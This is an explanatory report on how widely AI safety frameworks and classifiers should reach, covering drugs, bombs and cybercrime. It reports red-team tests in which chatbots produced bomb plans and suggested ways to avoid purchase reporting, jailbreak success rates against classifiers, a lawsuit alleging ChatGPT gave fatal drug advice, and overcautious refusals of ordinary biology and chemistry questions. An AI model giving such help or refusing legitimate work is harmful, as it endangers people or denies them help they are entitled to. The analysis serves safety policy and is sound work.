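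The overlap is only partial, since people who make a drug don't learn from it how to disperse a toxic agent or handle it safely. The shared part is largely what any chemistry student learns, so a classifier that blocked it would mostly block students. It would be better to treat repeated requests for help with an illegal synthesis as a reason to look more closely at an account. Monitoring conversations afterwards is better suited to this than blocking them instantly.

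### Chemistry that other people need

The same facts about a drug can help someone make it, prescribe it, or survive taking it. Pharmacists need to know which medicines interact, and poison centres need to know what a toxic dose does. Anthropic offers vetted access to organisations, but this is little use here because people with questions about drugs are often members of the public, who could not realistically apply before asking whether two pills are safe together.

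Two lawsuits show what can go wrong when a chatbot answers. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an overdose in May 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI a year later. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, they allege that ChatGPT at first refused his questions about drugs but began advising him on how to take them after GPT-4o came out in 2024. They also allege that when he felt ill on the night he died, ChatGPT suggested a sedative that was dangerous with what he had already taken.

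Futurism's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student* reports that the chatbot warned the student that the combination could be risky. But according to the complaint, it never told him the mixture could kill him or urged him to get medical help. These allegations give the family's side of the conversations. OpenAI replied that he had used a version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

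Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose* reports that the teenager's family wants the court to make ChatGPT shut down all discussions of illegal drugs. A refusal would have kept the alleged suggestion from him. But a complete ban would also block a plain warning that the mixture could be fatal and that he should call an ambulance, and such a warning might have helped him more than a refusal.

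Public health workers call this approach harm reduction, which means trying to make drug use less dangerous for people who are unlikely to stop. Whether chatbots should follow it depends partly on what people do after a refusal. Some may decide not to take the drug, while others may guess the dose or ask a less careful source. Little published research seems to follow people after a refusal, so both sides argue mostly from intuition. Studying what users do next would be more useful here than further measuring how often models refuse.

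In the second case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Her medication was legal, so even a total ban on discussing illegal drugs would not have covered it.

Both cases concern people who took drugs, not people who made them. They are a strong reason to improve medical answers for everyone, but they provide very little evidence about whether help with drug making should have a capability threshold. Anthropic's newer wording similarly names production and sale but not use.

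### Saving the strictest measures for the worst harms

Companies also argue that stronger safeguards should be reserved for harms the world could not recover from. Anthropic says its policy should not require extraordinarily restrictive measures whose costs outweigh their benefits and that could detract from its other work on risk. Classifiers need computing power, vetting users takes staff, and outside testers can examine only a limited number of fields. If a company spread the same people across drugs, bombs and biology, its protection against a pandemic might weaken.

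A death from a bomb or an overdose is as permanent as one from a pandemic. But a pandemic can keep spreading after the first attack, while a bombing ends and emergency services can respond. That difference justifies stricter protection for biology, but it doesn't justify leaving everything else to safeguards that people can defeat in an afternoon or two.

The available figures suggest a large gap between the two levels of protection. In Anthropic's challenge, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifier on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours for each plan.

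The comparison is rough. Eight detailed answers are harder to get than one plan, and the people involved had different skills. Anthropic also later deployed classifiers that were smaller than the early one and might be easier to defeat. Still, the results suggest that a classifier built for a specific field can make it meaningfully harder for someone to get a lot of information about that field.

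Baseline safeguards can improve without any change to a framework. All four companies told GAO that their safeguards had improved since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests on GPT-6 Astra and found more refusals and safer alternatives, though IBTimes UK notes that GAO's report did not independently verify this. If improvements like these last, the case for a new threshold is weaker. But they are voluntary, so companies can drop them, and no framework requires a company to show that its next model is at least as hard to misuse for a bombing.

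SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, gave a less reassuring reply. It said that its moderation varies by account and that the paid American accounts GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones, FedScoop reports. But a determined attacker in the United States could buy a subscription, even if such accounts are less risky on average.

Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) argues that how much these failures matter depends on the other defences behind the chatbot, most of which it considers unfinished. This is a useful way to think about scope, because a weak refusal matters less if shops report suspicious purchases and the police follow up. But a company cannot take those defences for granted, particularly when its own chatbot suggests ways to avoid them, as both chatbots in GAO's bomb scenario did.

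A company could apply safeguards lighter than ASL-3 to conventional attacks. It could test each new model on planning them, publish the result, and add closer monitoring if the model gives novices much more help than a search engine does. Google DeepMind's lower tier for "significant" harm already calls for a proportionate response to lesser CBRN threats. Extending that idea to bombs would be far less burdensome than extending ASL-3 to them. The case is weaker for drug making, because a single act harms fewer people and legitimate demand for the same chemistry is large.

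### One question from three people

A student, a drug maker and a weapons maker each ask a chatbot how chemists purify a solid that has come out of a reaction with impurities in it. The answer is in any introductory laboratory manual. What each of them gets depends on which safeguards the company uses and on what else they have typed:

| Safeguards | Student | Drug maker | Weapons maker |
|---|---|---|---|
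| Baseline only | Answer | Refusal if the conversation reveals the purpose, otherwise an answer | Refusal if the conversation reveals the purpose, otherwise an answer |
| Baseline plus weapons classifiers | Answer | Same as with baseline only | Probable block if the conversation reveals weapons work |
| Baseline plus weapons and drug classifiers | Answer, with some risk of a mistaken block | Probable block if the conversation reveals drug making | Probable block if the conversation reveals weapons work |
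| Block on all such questions | No answer | No answer | No answer |

If all three ask the question on its own, only the total block would stop them, and it would also refuse a student with homework. SB 53 would not count the answer as a catastrophic risk in any of the three cases, because the information is public in much the same form. That seems right, because the question reveals nothing about the person asking and, according to Walsh, quoted in FedScoop, this technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question.

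Suppose the student asks about melting points and leaves, while the weapons maker keeps asking for the next step until the conversation is plainly about a toxic agent. A classifier could then recognise it. A careful weapons maker could start a new conversation for each question, but the company could still connect the questions by reviewing the whole account.

Suppose a drug maker describes a failed batch to a model and asks what went wrong. No manual contains the answer, because it depends on what this person did, so the argument that the information is already public does not apply. If the model diagnoses the problem correctly, it has helped as a skilled accomplice would. Under the current frameworks, only the baseline safeguards are there to prevent this.

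## What does a wider scope cost, and does it weaken the safeguards?

The main drawback of widening a classifier's scope to lesser harms is that it mistakenly blocks more legitimate users with each new topic. Widening the scope weakens protection against mass-casualty weapons mainly when the old and new harms have to share something limited, such as a cut-off score or a team of reviewers. Computing cost used to be another reason for a narrow scope, but Anthropic has since made its classifiers far cheaper to run.

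### How a classifier gets its scope

Written rules, like the groups of uses that Anthropic drew up for ASL-3, define what a blocking classifier covers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers write a list of forbidden topics and a list of permitted ones, together called a constitution. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits questions about common medicines, school chemistry and baking.

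A language model without refusal training then writes sample requests and answers for each topic. The researchers remove accidental refusals, then translate, reword and disguise the rest to make more samples. They use these to train two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every word or part of a word, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a cut-off.

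Lowering a classifier's cut-off catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cut-offs and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on mistaken refusals. In longer conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the rate of mistaken refusals by at most half a percentage point. To add a topic, a company has to write new rules, generate new examples, retrain the classifiers and set the cut-offs again.

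The "harmless" list also includes building a bomb, creating ransomware and planning a school shooting, because Anthropic wanted this classifier to leave such requests to the model's other safeguards. When the researchers removed these examples from the training data, the classifiers performed worse, so a narrow classifier seems to benefit from training on other kinds of harm labelled as out of scope. That result doesn't show how well a classifier would perform if Anthropic also trained it to block requests about bombs.

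### What Anthropic measured

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody found a single method that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

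The team then built smaller classifiers for chemical weapons alone. In automated tests, these cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a two-stage system. In the first stage, a probe checks all traffic using a simple calculation on signals that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier that takes more compute and reads the prompt and answer together. The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month to measure how much it would refuse.

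| System | Scope | Result of attacks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | CBRN weapons | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% | Not reported |
| Improved classifiers, 2025 | Chemical weapons | Success fell from 86% to under 5% in automated tests | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 23.7% on top of running the model |
| Two-stage system, 2026 | CBRN weapons | One serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak, in about 1,736 hours | 0.05% | 3.5% of the cost of the older type of classifier |

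The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the drop must have come from something other than the new design, perhaps different cut-offs. The gain in protection is more convincing. Testers found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often per query as in the older design, although some of the test questions had changed. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

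All these figures are for a narrow scope. None of the three systems had to recognise drug making, ordinary bombs or fraud, so the figures don't show how large the downsides of a much wider classifier would be.

A comparison within the 2025 work comes closest to testing the effect of breadth. With rules covering CBRN weapons, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, compared with the 0.38-point increase for chemical weapons alone. This suggests that a wider scope leads to more wrong refusals, but the systems also differed in other ways, including their training data. The 2026 system covers CBRN weapons and refuses far less than either, so better methods can more than offset the effect of a few extra topics.

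### Who gets blocked by mistake

Averages across all traffic understate the effect on scientists, because most people never ask a chatbot about chemistry. The 2025 classifiers for chemical weapons wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% in another with much harder questions. The model already refused 3.6% of real users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions at the same level of protection. The 2026 probes, which need little compute, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

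Newer models still have this problem. In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like substance helps laboratories remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes microbes easier to identify. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four models that anyone can download all answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, rated the best answers from two of the downloadable models above Opus 5's.

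This was only one question, and Quick graded the answers himself. Still, it shows that a mistaken block may achieve little when good alternatives cost a few cents. Constantinides also found Claude's behaviour erratic. Opus refused a basic question about DNA structure in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

Some mistaken blocks may have more serious consequences. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia elmondja, hogyan kell biológiai fegyvert csinálni?* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. It also reports that OpenAI's leaders were reluctant to make their models refuse many biology questions because health workers and drug researchers rely on them. Both accounts are second-hand, but they show that companies can weigh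 the same trade-off differently.

The largest real experiment with a wide scope was Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and some AI development work. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure, which counts exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges. If a typical session had 20, a system that flagged 0.05% of exchanges would interrupt about 1% of sessions.

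The launch safeguards affected biologists much more than the average user. In cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that they blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The essay is polemical, but the complaint is consistent with Fable 5's near-total block on biology at launch.

Anthropic said it blocked so widely because a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build, delaying the model for everyone else. The block therefore included a wide "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. To narrow it in August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Much of the original unnecessary blocking therefore came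 from launching before the rules were ready, rather than from any fixed limit on how well a classifier can sort biology questions.

The wide scope also made outside testing harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded switches to a weaker model in a separate log rather than in the answer. Independent testers had to search those logs to find out which model had done the work. The restrictions on AI development were at first invisible to users. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restrictions visible, but warned that mistaken blocks might increase as it refined the classifiers.

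### Exemptions for vetted users

The ASL-3 exemptions for vetted users protect some legitimate work. Anthropic originally offered them to organisations it had an established relationship with. It checked that each organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's usage policy. It continued to monitor these organisations and could turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

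In September 2026, Anthropic kept Fable public and Mythos restricted. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 has safeguards designed to support cybersecurity and life sciences work. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for life scientists and security teams.

These programmes can take time to set up. Fable 5 launched in June, but in August Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* said that life science research was still blocked in the company's most capable model and called an access programme for scientists a priority. A company that widens its scope before it can vet the affected users leaves them without the model in the meantime.

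A wider scope also means more exemptions, and an attacker could exploit any exempt account. A drug classifier might require exemptions for pharmacists, addiction clinics and forensic laboratories, any of which could have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. A scientific career doesn't prove good intentions either. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked accounts whose work could support biological weapons. The users in its case studies were working scientists, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm.

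### Ten dangerous requests in ten million

When dangerous requests are very rare, most of a classifier's flags can be false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a company handles 10 million exchanges a day, and in ten of them someone seeks help with a mass-casualty weapon. A narrow classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, or about 5,000 harmless exchanges. Only about one flag in 557 is then a true case.

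The company then replaces it with a wider classifier that also covers drug making. The new one still catches the same nine weapons requests, along with 4,500 drug requests, but it wrongly flags 0.5% of the other exchanges, or about 50,000. Only about one flag in 6,057 now concerns mass casualties.

The automatic block is as strong as before, because the system stops the same nine requests. But the people who review flags afterwards have many more to read. Suppose they can read 5,000 a day. With the narrow classifier, they see almost every flag, including nearly all the weapons requests. With the wider one, they see fewer than a tenth of the flags and, if they choose at random, on average less than one of the nine. They could easily miss someone who is blocked once and then keeps trying.

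The company could instead keep the narrow classifier and add a separate one for drugs:

| Design | Harmless exchanges flagged | Drug requests flagged | Weapons requests flagged | Flags for each weapons request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow classifier | 5,000 | 0 | 9 | 557 |
| One wider classifier | 50,000 | 4,500 | 9 | 6,057 |
| Two classifiers: weapons | 5,000 | 0 | 9 | 557 |
| Two classifiers: drugs | 45,000 | 4,500 | 0 | Not applicable |

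With two classifiers, the reviewers can read the weapons flags first and lose nothing. About one flag in 11 in the drug queue is a true case, so reviewing even a small sample would be useful. But using two classifiers doesn't help the users whose harmless questions are flagged. There are still 50,000 of them a day, assuming the two classifiers make different mistakes.

The example assumes that reviewers can recognise a "true case", which is generous. In the investigation that McPhillips describes, Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that might be concerning. That number isn't comparable with the invented ten a day, because one effort can involve many exchanges and the count includes only the cases Anthropic found. But it does suggest that serious cases are rare, and that reviewers who find a possible case may still face the hardest question, which is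 whether it is a true one.

### Lighter responses to lesser harms

To help the other users, the company has to change what happens after a flag. It could block an exchange immediately when the weapons classifier flags it, but let the answer through when only the drug classifier does, and review the account if there are more flags. Some drug makers would then get an answer or two before anyone noticed, which is easier to accept than the same delay with a pandemic weapon.

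Suppose a harmless user has 20 exchanges a week, and the drug classifier wrongly flags 0.45% of them at random. About 9% of these users would get at least one flag in a week, but only about 0.4% would get two or more. If the classifier caught 90% of questions about making drugs, someone who asked 20 of them would almost certainly get at least two flags. A rule that requires two flags would therefore spare most harmless users and still find most persistent drug makers.

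But real mistakes are concentrated among certain users, such as chemistry students, who ask many of the questions that are hardest to classify. If the classifier flagged 26% of those questions, the rate Sharma and colleagues found on the hardest test, a student who asked 20 would almost certainly be flagged at least twice. Reviewers would therefore have to read the conversations before any account was suspended.

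Anthropic already has some responses milder than refusal, including the slower monitoring in ASL-3. Fable 5 uses another, which is to send the request to a weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI first runs a quick filter to check whether a conversation concerns biology, then inspects more closely only those that do.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. People may accept that to prevent a pandemic but object to it as a way to catch drug makers, particularly if they are asking about their own drug use.

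### When breadth weakens protection

The strongest technical argument for a narrow scope is that adding drugs to a classifier with a shared cut-off can weaken protection against mass-casualty weapons. If the company in the example accepted no more than 5,000 mistaken flags a day, the wider classifier would need a much higher cut-off and might catch six of the ten weapons requests instead of nine. Separate cut-offs avoid this only if the company also accepts more mistaken flags in total or responds to drug flags more gently.

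A broad concept of harm may also cause problems in training. Sharma and colleagues got better results starting from a model with no safety training than from one already trained to refuse harmful requests in general. They suspect that the second model's broader concept of harm interfered with training. For instance, it might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while their rules covered only chemical weapons. This is a reason to build separate classifiers, each with its own rules, rather than one for everything dangerous.

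The cost of extra specialists, testers and vetting staff depends mostly on what a company is willing to spend. Anthropic's first reward programme paid out $95,000, a modest sum for a developer of frontier models, though salaries and computing would add to it. A company can find experts on drug synthesis or explosives outside its biosecurity team, so weakening its biology work by moving staff to work on drugs is a staffing decision.

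The case for a narrow scope has weakened most on computing. In 2025, classifiers added almost a quarter to the computing needed to run a model, so a second set was a serious burden. In the 2026 design, the probe uses almost no computing, and nearly all the extra computing comes from the second stage, which handles a small share of traffic. If a drug classifier of the same design sent another 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, the weapons and drug classifiers together would add about 7% as much computing as the older classifiers did for weapons alone. Drug questions are more common than weapons questions, so the real share could be higher, but even at several times that share, the new classifiers would use less computing than the old ones.

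The same effort may also give less protection against the harms a wider scope adds than it does against weapons. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker must complete a series of steps. The attacker has a 95% chance of success at each step with an unprotected AI, and classifiers reduce this to 77% on average. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about two in a million. Over three steps, it falls only from 86% to 46%. The percentages are assumptions, but the pattern is plausible, and it implies that classifiers would do less to stop a short task, such as mixing a simple explosive, than a long weapons project.

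Good and bad requests can be identical, as in the example of the student, the drug maker and the weapons maker. Better engineering is less likely to remove this limit than any other. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* makes the same point about scientists, and a vaccine researcher may need to grow the same virus as an attacker. A larger classifier can learn more chemistry and make fewer obvious mistakes, but it can't detect intent that isn't evident in the conversation. Widening the scope to include drugs or explosives would bring in many more of these ambiguous requests.

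## Should ordinary cybercrime count, or only attacks on critical systems?

AI companies disagree about how much cybercrime a safety framework should cover. OpenAI has a threshold that a model can reach by making ordinary attacks much easier to carry out in large numbers, Meta includes mass fraud, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Ordinary cybercrime is hard to separate from attacks on critical systems because attackers can use the same skills to break into a dentist's server or a power company's, and defenders need those skills too.

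### One skill for every target

Many cyberattacks start with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model announced on 5 November 2026, suggests how widely the skill applies. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), it found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. It produced working exploits for 948 of 1,724 vulnerabilities in the core of Linux, an operating system that runs on small firms' servers as well as industrial equipment. In a mock power plant, it found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data from protective relays, which tell circuit breakers when to cut the power.

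The possible harm is much harder to judge from a request to find a flaw in a remote-login program than from a request for help with a nerve agent, because the damage depends on who uses the program and how many of them an attacker reaches. If each victim loses $20,000, the same request could lead to $20,000 of damage at one dental practice or $2 billion across 100,000 small firms. It might also endanger a city if the attacker uses the flaw against a water company's systems.

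A defender might type the same request. Security teams have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they often write an exploit to prove that the flaw is serious. OpenAI gave Mozilla, which makes Firefox, proposed fixes along with tests that reproduced the flaws.

### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI sets its High threshold at a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (well-protected) targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. Neither route requires a critical target or a new kind of attack. OpenAI worries that such a model could favour attackers over defenders by increasing the volume of attacks that already happen.

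The High threshold therefore covers ordinary cybercrime, but only at a large scale. OpenAI's framework is about severe harm, and if each attack did $20,000 of damage, it would take 10 million attacks to reach $200 billion, the lowest reading of "hundreds of billions". But to rate a model High, OpenAI only has to judge that the model removes the bottleneck, not predict that many attacks.

OpenAI also has the High threshold because a model that is good at hacking might get around the company's own technical restrictions, which would make every other risk harder to control. At that level, OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use as well as against misuse.

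The Critical threshold covers attacks on much better-protected targets. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems.

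OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines High more narrowly than the framework does. It describes models that can develop zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial plants. A model that automated attacks on thousands of badly maintained servers would fit the framework's wording but might not fit this description. If OpenAI's testers use the narrower version, they could miss the growth in ordinary attacks that the framework gives as its reason for the threshold.

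Meta starts from three outcomes, all of which involve large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss". The first is an attack on an organisation whose security is "typical for that class of environment". This is a lower bar than "hardened", so a hospital with the usual weaknesses would count. Meta's examples include holding a company to ransom and stealing its most important intellectual property, so a single victim could be enough if the loss were large. The second is the automated use of zero-days that would take human experts a month or more to find in popular software, and the third is mass fraud. In each case, AI must make the attack much cheaper or faster.

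Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks that could cause severe harm. Its lower level, for "significant" harm, would suit ordinary cybercrime but doesn't yet cover cyberattacks.

| Framework | What its cyber threshold covers | Does ordinary cybercrime count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out | Yes, as a large increase in volume |
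| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets, with little or no human direction | No |
| Meta, version 2 | Attacks on typically protected organisations, zero-days in popular software, and mass fraud | Yes, if the losses are "significant" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Cyberattacks that could cause severe harm | Only if the harm is severe |
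| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber threshold | No |

Meta's wording covers less severe harms than the other labs' wording does, but it is also the vaguest, because the company gives no figure for "significant financial loss". Most people would consider a gang's theft of $50 million from pensioners a significant loss, but Meta could still decide that it isn't catastrophic.

### The row missing from Anthropic's table

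The threshold table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks. This affects both what the company must guard against and what it must publish. Its regular risk reports must analyse the threat models in the table "at a minimum", so Anthropic may include cyberattacks but doesn't have to.

The row on automated research could still cover cyberattacks. Once a model can dramatically speed up research, Anthropic recommends that developers show no user will become significantly more likely to cause "catastrophic harm", and it doesn't restrict this to harm from weapons. But the recommendation doesn't apply to models below that threshold, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

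Anthropic has restricted its models' hacking abilities anyway, with cyber classifiers on Fable 5 and vetted access to its Mythos models. The policy allows this, since Anthropic states that its commitments do not preclude "cautionary action" in other circumstances.

There is a reasonable case for leaving cyber out, since very few cyberattacks come close to a catastrophe as Anthropic defines it and a short policy is easier to follow. But judging attacks by that definition would also support a threshold for the few that do come close, such as one that disabled power across a continent.

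The gap matters mainly because a voluntary restriction is easier to drop. Anthropic could remove its cyber classifiers without breaking any commitment in its threshold table. If a risk report had described the classifiers, the company would have to disclose the change, but it wouldn't first have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. Adding a cyber row to the table would add little burden for Anthropic, which already has the safeguards and vetting programme that the row would probably require.

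### How OpenAI handled Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would start with restrictions to stop people using its coding models for crime, and later shift towards helping defenders (The Decoder, *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*). He also argued for releasing current models quickly, so that people could secure their software before stronger models arrived.

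Within six months, OpenAI had a stronger model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. All of OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at High. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

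On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the model's training data. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that were made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

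These results are impressive, but they don't quite match the threshold's wording, which refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI's examples are browsers and an operating system, not power stations or hospital networks. Critical systems often run on the same common software, so extending the results to them is reasonable, but it is still a judgement that OpenAI made from its own tests. OpenAI was right to act on that judgement rather than wait for a model to break into a real power station.

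OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model the most capable it has broadly deployed. The public version could do defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber features first, and approved defenders were to get them later.

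OpenAI's formal aim was to stop attacks on hardened targets. The block on creating exploits covers much more, because writing an exploit for a hardened browser takes the same skill as writing one for a neglected office server. Safeguards designed for the worst attacks therefore also hinder ordinary criminals, even though Critical doesn't cover ordinary crime.

Safeguards don't stop everyone. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's training, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further protections, including classifiers and stricter rules for accounts it considers risky. But one answer may be enough for a small crime, whereas a long campaign against a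 power company needs many.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but for developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops.

### Harm below the catastrophic line

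In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used Anthropic's coding tool in an espionage campaign against critical infrastructure. The campaign caused no reported deaths or billion-dollar loss, so it does not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm and almost certainly does not meet Anthropic's or California's.

The campaign also shows that "only attacks on critical systems" is ambiguous. The campaign is in scope if the phrase means any attack on a critical system, but not if it means only attacks that damage one, because spies usually want a system to keep running while they read what is on it. A company that wants to catch such a campaign has to define its scope by the target or by what the model can do. Under a severity threshold, the intrusion would not count until someone used the stolen access to cause destruction.

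Anthropic disclosed the campaign about three months before OpenAI released its first High-rated model. Capable attackers were therefore using AI models in serious operations before OpenAI had treated any of its own models as High. This doesn't prove that OpenAI set the High threshold in the wrong place, because the two companies' models and tests differ.

Most victims of cybercrime are of no interest to foreign spies. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* mentions that AI has turned old flaws in PHP, a common language for building websites, into mass attempts at exploitation. The article doesn't report any losses from these attempts. Still, OpenAI's High threshold describes this kind of growth in volume, which doesn't require zero-days or hardened targets. The victims are likely to be people who haven't updated their websites.

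Such work may also be cheap. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's Linux project cost $1.2 million. If that paid for all 948 exploits, each cost about $1,270. A criminal gang could afford many exploits at that price if it could get access to a model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber.

A scope limited to catastrophic attacks on critical systems leaves out much of the harm that people suffer now. Whether that is a fault depends on what else protects them. Baseline safeguards still apply, and so do ordinary defences such as software updates and backups, which work against most attackers whether or not they use AI. A framework that covered every hacked website would apply its strongest measures to almost any model that can write code, so those measures would no longer be reserved for dangerous models.

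### What defenders lose

The objection to a wide scope is stronger in cybersecurity than in chemistry, because far more people legitimately need the dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from the leading models. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted users. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* that the model completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, far more than the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI still rated it High rather than Critical. Much of the gap between the two models therefore came from restrictions on the standard one.

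OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the two tiers of the company's access programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, provides general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work. Daybreak Red provides specialist models to people authorised to test exploits. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated Critical, initially went only to select Red customers. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI was worried about what the model could do in the wrong hands.

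The gap between the tiers is wide. ETV Bharat reports that in one test, which involved breaking into business software from outside, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused them all. A security team with Blue access might therefore get help finding a flaw in its own server but not proving that an outsider could exploit it. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue leave them behind attackers, who can download an open model and remove its guardrails.

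That complaint is most convincing for ordinary crime. Someone who attacks neglected websites through old, well-known flaws may do well enough with a weaker model that anyone can download, so withholding Astra's best features barely slows him down. He would need something closer to Astra to attack a hardened power company, so the restriction is more useful there. The strictest limits therefore give the most protection where the targets are critical, and everywhere else they may hurt defenders more than they help them.

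Small organisations are also the least likely to get through a vetting process. A dental practice has no security team to apply for Daybreak, although the firm that looks after its computers might apply. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. This should help, but OpenAI says the programme includes "thousands" of professionals, and there are millions of small businesses.

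### Checking permission instead of importance

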